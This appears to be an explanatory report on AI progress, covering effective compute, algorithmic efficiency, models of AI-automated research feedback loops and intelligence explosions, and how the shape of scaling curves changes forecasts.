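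Some better training methods improve the results a developer can expect from a run of any size, including one larger than anyone has tried, which makes larger runs more attractive. Epoch expects DeepSeek's changes to model design to keep working at larger scales. But distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, mostly lets more developers reach results that somebody has already achieved.

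When AI gets cheaper, customers may also use it in place of other things they pay for, such as human labour. Total spending on AI can then rise even though each use costs less.

Epoch's historical comparison supports the idea that spending on computing can rise as efficiency improves, then eventually fall. Between 1945 and 2006 the price of computation fell more than a trillionfold, and spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. In AI, spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while efficiency improved quickly. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have paid for larger models anyway.

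Epoch's forecast therefore depends on what AI can still learn to do. If AI stayed at the level of chatbots, the market would saturate and better algorithms would save money. If AI could replace workers in every job, businesses might spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. In the United States, that would raise spending on computing hardware from 0.6% of GDP to about 60%. This hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings. Growing budgets could drive a long acceleration, but sustaining it beyond that point would require a much larger economy.

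### When AI does the research

The most discussed feedback loop is AI doing the research that makes AI more efficient. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because although better machines increase the amount of research, each new improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

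Eth and Davidson compare these two effects in a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need just three papers and finish in a month and a half. The doublings then keep getting shorter, and in the model infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

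To apply this to real data, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Efficiency A is then proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research. Doubling A requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

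| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Five doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4x | 2x | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 1.35x | 9.9 months |
| 1 | 2x | 1x | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.41x | 0.71x | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 1.26x | 0.63x | 2.4 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, but it can still be fast while it slows. At r = 0.7, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, yet efficiency rises 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined.

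The condition also explains how r could be above 1 today without any acceleration. People still do much of the research, and their number doesn't double when efficiency does.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast a field's efficiency grew with how fast its research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, which generally used the number of researchers as a proxy for effort.

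| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It divides a typical 28% annual gain in the efficiency of algorithms by the 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, where the central estimate is above 1, though not all of the range is.

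They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning or giving a model tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might entirely new abilities. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more compute every year.

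At the low end of that final range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the high end it takes 0.71 times as long. The data don't show which is closer to the truth, and much of the range comes from judgment. The image recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson argue that the figure is still informative because developers can turn savings in training into larger and more capable models.

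Cunningham and colleagues calculate a similar ratio for language models. They estimate that efficiency and research effort, which includes staff and experimental compute, have both been growing threefold a year. This gives a return of 1, which is on the boundary.

### Limits from experiments and training time

If the supply of chips were fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this. Researchers could learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also plan experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts.

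These workarounds would help less if past algorithmic gains depended on growing scale. Each increase in compute may have given researchers a fresh set of easy improvements that only work at the new size, and Eth and Davidson accept that this supply would run out on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. Beyond that point they add nothing until developers get more compute, however many AI researchers are at work.

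Training time is a separate obstacle. The largest models take months to train, and a new model can't speed up research until it's finished. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Given a 30-fold gain, developers might cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model better. About a third of the gain, counted in doublings, would then go into speed. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this makes it harder to improve models fast enough to sustain the acceleration.

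Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date. A minimum training time would therefore rule out infinitely many doublings in eight months, but not a less extreme acceleration.

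### Is the loop closing?

AI systems already do a large share of the programming at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at the company, which develops the Claude models, first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

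Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is a better measure of research than code volume, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

OpenAI's researchers have also increased their use of AI quickly. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI and programming. Willison guessed that the summer jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much sooner the agents bring the next improvement.

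Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much faster research would have to become for the loop to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their data, one extra point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute. With a return to research of 1, getting that 15% from better algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive. If the productivity gain is smaller, each round of progress adds less than the next round needs.

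Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required research productivity to rise roughly tenfold.

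The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion, because research also needs compute. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point over the same span.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth for all the methods used to build a model. Using tenfold in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the fourfold productivity gain would be enough to meet. So the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends on which efficiency estimate is right, as well as on how much staff exaggerate.

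If developers divide their research budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI models indicates how much their research depends on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from 2023 which imply that a model one point better is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI labour. On those figures, AI would have to account for between about half and all of research spending before the loop reached the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This strongly suggests that the loop is getting stronger, although the increase may have started from a very low level.

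In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the evidence from 2026.

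Direct tests of AI agents on research problems have been less impressive than the usage figures. The Decoder, a news site, described a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small further improvements.

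The late starting point matters because people had already found the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. Such an agent could speed up research noticeably when it first arrives, then contribute much less once the easy improvements are gone, until a more capable model can find harder ones.

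AI's uneven abilities could end an acceleration in a similar way. Suppose two processes each use half the compute for training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call accelerations that end this way "growth spurts" and expect the first ones in work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to check, because researchers may have to do an expensive training run to find out whether it is better.

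## The case that the two trends alone cannot decide

Pessimists and optimists about AI progress cite the same rise in effective compute. A third view is that neither forecast follows from this rise, because compute and efficiency are both inputs, and a forecast must also account for how performance responds to them. OpenAI made part of this point when it published the compute trend, calling compute one input to progress and cautioning that past trends were not enough to predict what would happen while the growth continued.

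### How the pace depends on the curve

Let x be the number of times effective compute has doubled since some starting date, which is the base-2 logarithm of its growth factor. Let g be the number of doublings per year. Growth in compute and growth in efficiency both add to g, which was about 4.3 from 2012 to 2018, according to figures from OpenAI and from Hernandez and Brown. Suppose performance depends only on x, so that performance = f(x) for some increasing function f.

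The pace of progress is then

pace = f'(x) × g

The slope f'(x) is the performance gained per doubling, so the formula multiplies the return per doubling by the number of doublings in a year. Differentiating once more gives the change in the pace over time:

change in pace = f''(x) × g² + f'(x) × g'

Here f''(x) is positive if each doubling adds more performance than the one before, and negative if it adds less. The last factor, g', is the rate at which g, the number of doublings per year, changes. Progress can speed up because later doublings add more performance or because doublings come more often. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would work by raising g.

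If compute and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, g is constant and g' is zero. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends only on f''(x), the bend in the curve, and nobody can work that out from the histories of compute and efficiency.

Those histories fit any rising record of performance. Suppose scores on a test rose every year from 2012 to 2018. Plotting each score against that year's effective compute, x, gives a rising curve that can serve as f. The curve is straight if the scores rose evenly, steepens if they shot up at the end, and flattens if they levelled off. The histories would conflict only with a record in which performance fell while effective compute rose.

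### What the 25-fold gain measures

Hernandez and Brown found the 25-fold efficiency gain by holding performance at AlexNet's level. On a graph of performance against compute, this gain is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves at that level. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains effective compute with the same graph, where a better method moves the whole curve to the left. The distance can be 25-fold whether the curves are steep or nearly flat.

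Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of such a shift. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. As an example of the access effect, they cite the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But working out how good a classifier $1,000 would have bought in 2021 requires knowing how steeply accuracy rises with spending. They drew curves to illustrate both effects, but noted that they were making no claim about the slopes.

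The 25-fold figure doesn't even determine whether better algorithms make the next FLOP more valuable. Suppose a new method needs 25 times less compute than the old one to reach any given level of performance, and two developers have equal training compute but use different methods. If performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the new method adds the same amount of performance at every scale, so the next FLOP adds as much as it did under the old method. If performance rises as effective compute to the power 0.1, the next FLOP adds 38% more than under the old method. If performance is measured by an error rate that falls as effective compute to the power −0.1, the next FLOP removes 28% less error than under the old method.

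Measuring the saving at several scales would help a little. Epoch AI's essay points out that the new curve may be steeper than the old one, in which case the saving grows with compute. A growing saving would show that the new method responds better to scale, but not how much performance either method gains per doubling of compute. To learn that, researchers have to fit a scaling law by training one method at several sizes and recording the results. For cases where a single efficiency factor would mean little, Hernandez and Brown recommended looking at the graph of the scaling law, "since it contains the entire picture".

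### Three curves over the same rise

Applying three different curves to the same inputs shows the effect of the curve's shape. If effective compute rises 7.5-million-fold at a steady rate over five equal time steps, it grows about 24-fold in each. The exponent of 0.1 is again chosen only for easy arithmetic.

| Step | Effective compute (E) | Performance as log E (base 10) | Performance as E^0.1 | Error as E^(−0.1) |
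|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 1.38 (+1.38) | 1.37 (+0.37) | 0.73 (−0.27) |
| 2 | 560 | 2.75 (+1.38) | 1.88 (+0.51) | 0.53 (−0.20) |
| 3 | 13,000 | 4.13 (+1.38) | 2.59 (+0.70) | 0.39 (−0.14) |
| 4 | 320,000 | 5.50 (+1.38) | 3.55 (+0.96) | 0.28 (−0.10) |
| 5 | 7.5 million | 6.88 (+1.38) | 4.87 (+1.32) | 0.21 (−0.08) |

If performance is measured as the logarithm of E, it grows at a constant pace. If it is measured as E^0.1, it grows 4.9-fold and speeds up, with the last step adding three and a half times as much as the first. The error rate falls to about a fifth of its starting value, but the last step removes less than a third as much error as the first.

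The return per FLOP falls sharply in every case. By the end, training compute has grown 300,000-fold, and one more FLOP adds 300,000 times less to the logarithm than it did at the start. It adds 62,000 times less to E^0.1 and removes about 1.5 million times less error. Progress can therefore accelerate even as each added FLOP contributes tens of thousands of times less.

The last two columns also describe the same system, since each is the reciprocal of the other. Suppose a program fails one task in ten at the start and about one in 49 by the end. The number of tasks it attempts per failure climbs from 10 to 49, faster and faster, while its failures per hundred tasks drop from 10 to about 2, more and more slowly. The failure rate halves once every ten doublings of effective compute, so the number of halvings grows at a constant pace, as in the logarithm column.

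Ord likewise measures performance by error when he points out that halving a language model's error takes about a million times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". That is a fair description of the error, but the reciprocal of the error would curve upwards over the same years if effective compute grew exponentially.

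### Chess ratings and long tasks

Computer chess is a real case where the verdict changes with the scale. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power that programs used while playing (not while training) grew by a factor of about 10^8, or 38% a year, and their ratings rose by about 38 Elo points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go.

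On the Elo scale, exponential growth in computing power produced steady progress. But the scale is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 Elo points means that a player can expect to win ten game points for every one lost. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies that ratio by four. Against an opponent of fixed strength, the ratio therefore grew roughly as computing power raised to the 0.6, and by this measure chess programs improved faster and faster for six decades. Measured by the percentage of game points won against the same opponent, their progress slowed almost to nothing once they were winning nearly every game.

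Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make a similar comparison for language models. They consider a task with many steps, in which the model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result. If p is the same at every step and mistakes are independent, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

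Accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% for that length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 percentage points for the first to 2 for the last.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired English words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-turn test would have shown almost no benefit from a larger model. Over many turns, the larger models took clearly longer to fall below 50% accuracy, although even the best of this group did so within 15 turns. The researchers saw no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing, but they had at most four sizes of each model and chose not to fit a scaling law. They also found that the formula's assumptions fail in practice. Models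 became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes, so accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

A change of scale can't remove every bend in a curve, though. Researchers have reported abilities that seem to appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improve smoothly when researchers measure the probability of each piece of the answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this idea on two multiple-choice exams by replacing accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and then with a measure of squared error. On both continuous measures, scores still began to improve only after the model's general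 prediction error had dropped below a certain level. At least some of the bends therefore seem to come from the models rather than the scoring.

### Rank among human professionals

Any record of progress can be made to look steady on an invented scale, but most such scales would measure nothing anyone cares about. Comparing models with people is more meaningful. Ryan Greenblatt does this in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guesses that ten times more effective compute could provide three times as many copies of a model, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. A model as good as the 2,000th best software engineer would then match the 100th best.

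Greenblatt also tries standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the average of their profession, and estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If skill is normally distributed, steady progress in standard deviations means accelerating progress in rank. In a profession of two million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank about threefold, from 1,000,000th to roughly 300,000th. Moving from three standard deviations above to four improves it more than fortyfold, from about 2,700th to 63rd.

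The difference between the two scales becomes large once a model passes the best human. Suppose a model starts level with the 100th best person in this profession and effective compute then grows a million-fold. On the rank scale, it ends up about as good as the best person from a million Earths, around two standard deviations above the best person on our Earth. On the other scale, it ends up around six standard deviations above the best person on our Earth.

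Evidence can favour one scale over the other here. Greenblatt thinks rank works better near the top of the human range, because AI systems have taken longer to pass through that part than a constant gain in standard deviations would predict. He thinks rank predicts too little progress above the human range. In Go, for example, he believes the best program that could be trained with 10^25 FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

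His estimate of the gain per tenfold increase is much less secure. It rests partly on human exams taken by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he thinks differed 10- to 30-fold in effective compute. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT's reading and mathematics sections, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. The same increase in effective compute therefore produced almost four times as large a gain on the calculus exam as on the SAT.

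The usefulness of a system also depends on more than its skill relative to people. Greenblatt notes that the best research scientists at an AI company are far more productive than the median one, so improvements at the top of that profession may be very valuable. By contrast, Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more accuracy would hardly matter.

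### Two figures from different tasks

OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase in compute raises a more basic problem, because it runs from AlexNet, which classifies photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Until someone chooses a performance scale that covers both, there is no measured gain to divide by the 18 doublings of compute between them, so the return per doubling is undefined.

Using the efficiency gain from image classification alone affects the combined figure less. Replacing that 25-fold gain with the 61-fold gain in machine translation would raise the total from 7.5 million to about 18 million, little more than one extra doubling. For Go, Hernandez and Brown had only one comparison, an eightfold efficiency gain from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero within a year, and they cautioned that it was mostly the work of one research group.

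OpenAI's estimates for individual systems allow a rough calculation for one task, image classification. Xception, a classifier from 2016, took about 5 petaflop/s-days to train, about 900 times as much as AlexNet. The efficiency record at the time was 4.3 times better than AlexNet's. Together, these figures imply that effective compute for image classification grew about 4,000-fold in four years, or 12 doublings. The combined trend for the whole field would give 17 doublings over the same period. Dividing the progress in image classification by 17 instead of 12 would underestimate its return per doubling by about 30%.

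### Which conclusions follow

The formula for the pace shows what else has to be true before a fact about inputs supports a conclusion about progress.

| Observation | Proposed conclusion | Extra premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| The growth rate of inputs rises, but the pace stays the same | The return per doubling is falling | The scale and the difficulty of the task have not changed |
| Inputs grow at a steady exponential rate, and the pace rises | The return per doubling is rising | No other input has grown faster |
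| Inputs grew more than people had thought | Each doubling bought less than they had thought | They had judged progress correctly |
| The growth rate of inputs falls | The pace will fall | The curve does not steepen |
| Compute and efficiency grow at steady exponential rates | Progress is accelerating | The curve steepens |
| The return per FLOP is falling | Progress will slow | Growth in inputs slows enough, or the curve flattens |

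The conclusion in the top row is easily confused with a weaker one, that the return per unit of input is falling. Greenblatt mentions that a fairly consistent rate of AI progress has taken ever-increasing inputs. If inputs grow by the same factor every year, this supports only the weaker conclusion. With steady progress, the return per doubling falls only if that factor rises from year to year. For example, if a developer gains 10 points a year while going from two doublings of input a year to four, its return falls from 5 points per doubling to 2.5.

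Oil exploration shows why the difficulty of the task matters. In Thompson, Ge and Manso's data, BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power. With computing power held constant, the success rate fell by 14 points a year, because the easier wells had already been drilled. BP therefore had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep its success rate steady. Someone who saw only the steady success rate and the rising computing power would wrongly conclude that computing power had stopped helping.

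Garfinkel's forecast of a slowdown relies on two of these inferences. The first is that observers had judged past progress correctly, which *On AI and Compute* disputes. The second is that progress would slow once compute grew more slowly. To test the second, suppose compute goes back to doubling every two years while efficiency still doubles every 16 months. Effective compute then doubles every 9.6 months instead of every 2.8, and g falls by a factor of 3.4.

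If performance follows the logarithm of effective compute, the pace falls by the same factor of 3.4 and stays there. If performance follows E^0.1, the pace falls just as far at first, but each doubling is then worth 7% more than the last, so the pace returns to its old level after about 18 doublings, or 14 years at the new rate. If performance is measured by errors, the pace falls by more than a factor of 3.4 and keeps falling. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore holds for the next several years on any of these curves. It would fail in that period only if the curve steepened much more sharply, for instance because a valuable ability appeared above some threshold.

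### Steady progress with falling returns

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) explains how progress can continue despite diminishing returns. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work that a plain reference version of the model would need, and separates it from the energy a developer uses. Efficiency is then logical compute per unit of energy. This is broader than algorithmic efficiency because better chips and less precise arithmetic also raise it.

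Suppose a developer spends the same amount of energy every year and efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the removable error as a share of its starting value is

(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2))^(−κ)

The expression in the outer brackets is the logical compute accumulated by year t, relative to the starting amount. Lu sets κ, the exponent of the scaling law, at 0.063. The table shows the formula's results for three rates of improvement.

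| Efficiency doublings per year | Error left after 10 years | Error left after 20 years | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 83% | about 60,000 years |
| 0.5 (Moore's law) | 75% | 60% | 29 years |
| 0.75 (every 16 months) | 69% | 50% | 20 years |

The returns are equally poor in all three rows, because every 10% cut in the error takes 5.3 times as much logical compute as the developer has used so far. Without efficiency gains, the cuts soon become very slow. With efficiency doubling every 16 months, they settle at one every 3.2 years on an unchanged energy budget. That pace is steady only in percentage terms, since each 10% cut removes less error than the one before.

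The title's claim that efficiency doublings are required depends on the budget being fixed. A budget that doubled regularly would have the same effect in the formula. Lu accepts that larger clusters and more power can supply part of the growth. In practice they have supplied more than half, since training compute has been growing faster than algorithmic efficiency.

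## Whether efficiency gains on old tasks carry over to the frontier

The calculation so far uses a single efficiency factor for training runs of every size. Hernandez and Brown measured their factor at the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012, and their 7.5-million-fold estimate applies it to runs with up to 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. The estimate is sound only if new methods reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at the top of that range as at the bottom.

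Catch-up efficiency is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some system already has. Researchers can measure it by training old and new models until both reach the same target. Frontier efficiency is the compute that new methods save at the largest scale, where no earlier system has reached the same result. Measuring it directly would require running the old method with far more compute than anyone has ever given it, so researchers have to extrapolate the old method's scaling law instead. The 25-fold gain is in catch-up efficiency, but the effective compute of the largest runs depends on frontier efficiency.

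### The choice of target

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed how much the measured rate of efficiency gains can depend on the accuracy target. They estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach each of five accuracy levels on ImageNet had halved. They counted only a model's first guess, a measure on which AlexNet scores about 63%. The last column converts their halving times into yearly reductions in compute.

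| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Implied saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000x |

Better algorithms look less important when the target is easy, because old models could also have reached it with more compute. Old models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might never reach it, so nearly all the progress counts as algorithmic. The last row isn't a believable rate of invention, because top models trained without extra data scored about 87% at the time, and older methods could not have come close to 88% with any amount of compute.

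According to Epoch AI, the estimated pace differs roughly tenfold depending on the target, but nearly all of that difference comes from the hardest target. Between the 60% and 80% targets, the halving time changes by only 13%, which fits Hernandez and Brown's finding of similar rates at the levels of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The choice of target therefore makes a large difference only near the limit of what existing systems can do, which is where the largest training runs are.

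Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to more than a hundred published models. In the equation, accuracy depends on compute, training data and year of publication. They measured a year's efficiency gain as the extra compute that would have raised accuracy by the same amount. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls inside that interval, but halving every nine months would bring a 256-fold gain over six years instead of 25-fold. The equation assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warned against taking this as evidence that progress had been steady.

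### Savings that help only with solved tasks

Part of a measured efficiency gain can come from how the original model was trained. For instance, stopping AlexNet's training early cuts the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Reducing the 25-fold gain in the same proportion gives 17-fold, and effective compute then rises 5.2-million-fold instead of 7.5-million-fold, a difference of only about half a doubling.

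A developer can also save compute by shrinking a model to suit an easy target. When Hernandez and Brown made a ResNet-50 shallower and narrower and gave it lower-resolution images, it needed 2.1 times less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Such shrinking doesn't help someone trying to beat the best existing model, although knowing how to choose a model's proportions helps at any size.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, shows the difference between the two kinds of efficiency most clearly. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This reduction was possible only because BERT had already been trained, so it is purely catch-up efficiency. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

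Hernandez and Brown credited the gain on ImageNet mainly to sparser connections within the network, shortcuts between layers, batch normalisation (which rescales signals during training), automated design and better proportions, so most of it probably did not come from such tricks. They considered these improvements fairly general, but acknowledged that they might do little for some reasoning tasks. They examined only tasks with heavy investment and large progress, so their results may not be typical of AI as a whole.

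### Reaching a result for the first time

Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low, mainly because their method counts efficiency gains only after someone has first reached a result. It therefore counts AlexNet's own gain over earlier image classifiers as zero, even though matching AlexNet by scaling up earlier methods would have taken much more compute, if it was possible at all.

They illustrated this with DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games. They wrote that scaling up DQN to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. Before methods like DQN, the only option was brute-force search, which would have taken astronomically more. They suggested that the first appearance of a capability might represent a 100-fold saving or more. Multiplying the 7.5 million by 100 would give a 750-million-fold rise in effective compute,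 or 29 doublings instead of 23.

The direction of this argument is convincing, but the size of the correction is a guess because nobody trained a giant DQN to play Go. The factor also grows without limit as the old method gets worse at the new task. The 88% row for ImageNet has the same problem. In both cases, a large factor mainly reflects the old method's inability to do the task, so multiplying it by the growth in compute gives a total with little meaning.

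The evidence from machine translation is firmer. Matching Seq2Seq, an early neural translation system, took 61 times less compute three years later, so the compute needed halved every six months. Matching GNMT, a stronger system, took nine times less compute after only a year. Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they may reflect one unusually good invention more than a trend. Both also still measure catch-up efficiency.

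### Savings that grow with scale

The Transformer also provides the best evidence that a saving can depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions had made language models more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 in a 2024 paper, but had not broken it down by invention.

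Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with its older counterpart and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. A newer way of representing word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the calculation that sets how strongly each unit responds) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the schedule for adjusting the model made less than 5% difference. Moving the step that rescales signals gave the largest reduction of any design change, a factor of 1.87.

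These savings don't multiply. When the researchers reversed four changes at once, they found that the changes had together saved only 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying their individual savings. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

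Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained both kinds of network at many sizes and fitted scaling laws. The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern version. Halving the removable error takes 1/b doublings of compute, or about 15 for the LSTM and 11 for the modern Transformer. Better algorithms therefore raised the return per doubling here, which is the exception Ord's argument allows.

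When two methods have different exponents, the saving from the newer one is

saving = k × C^(b_new / b_old − 1)

where C is the compute used by the newer method and k is a constant. For the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the saving grows as C^0.33, so ten times more compute roughly doubles it. The table applies the fitted curves, with rounded exponents, to larger and larger runs.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Saving over an LSTM with the same error |
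|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6x |
| 10^17 | 29x |
| 10^19 | 130x |
| 10^21 | 600x |
| 10^23 | 2,700x |

These figures assume a good division of compute between model size and training text. Before 2022, many developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which was to use ten times more compute on a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study recommended a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

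They used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute of a frontier model in 2023, and divided the gain since 2012 as follows.

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
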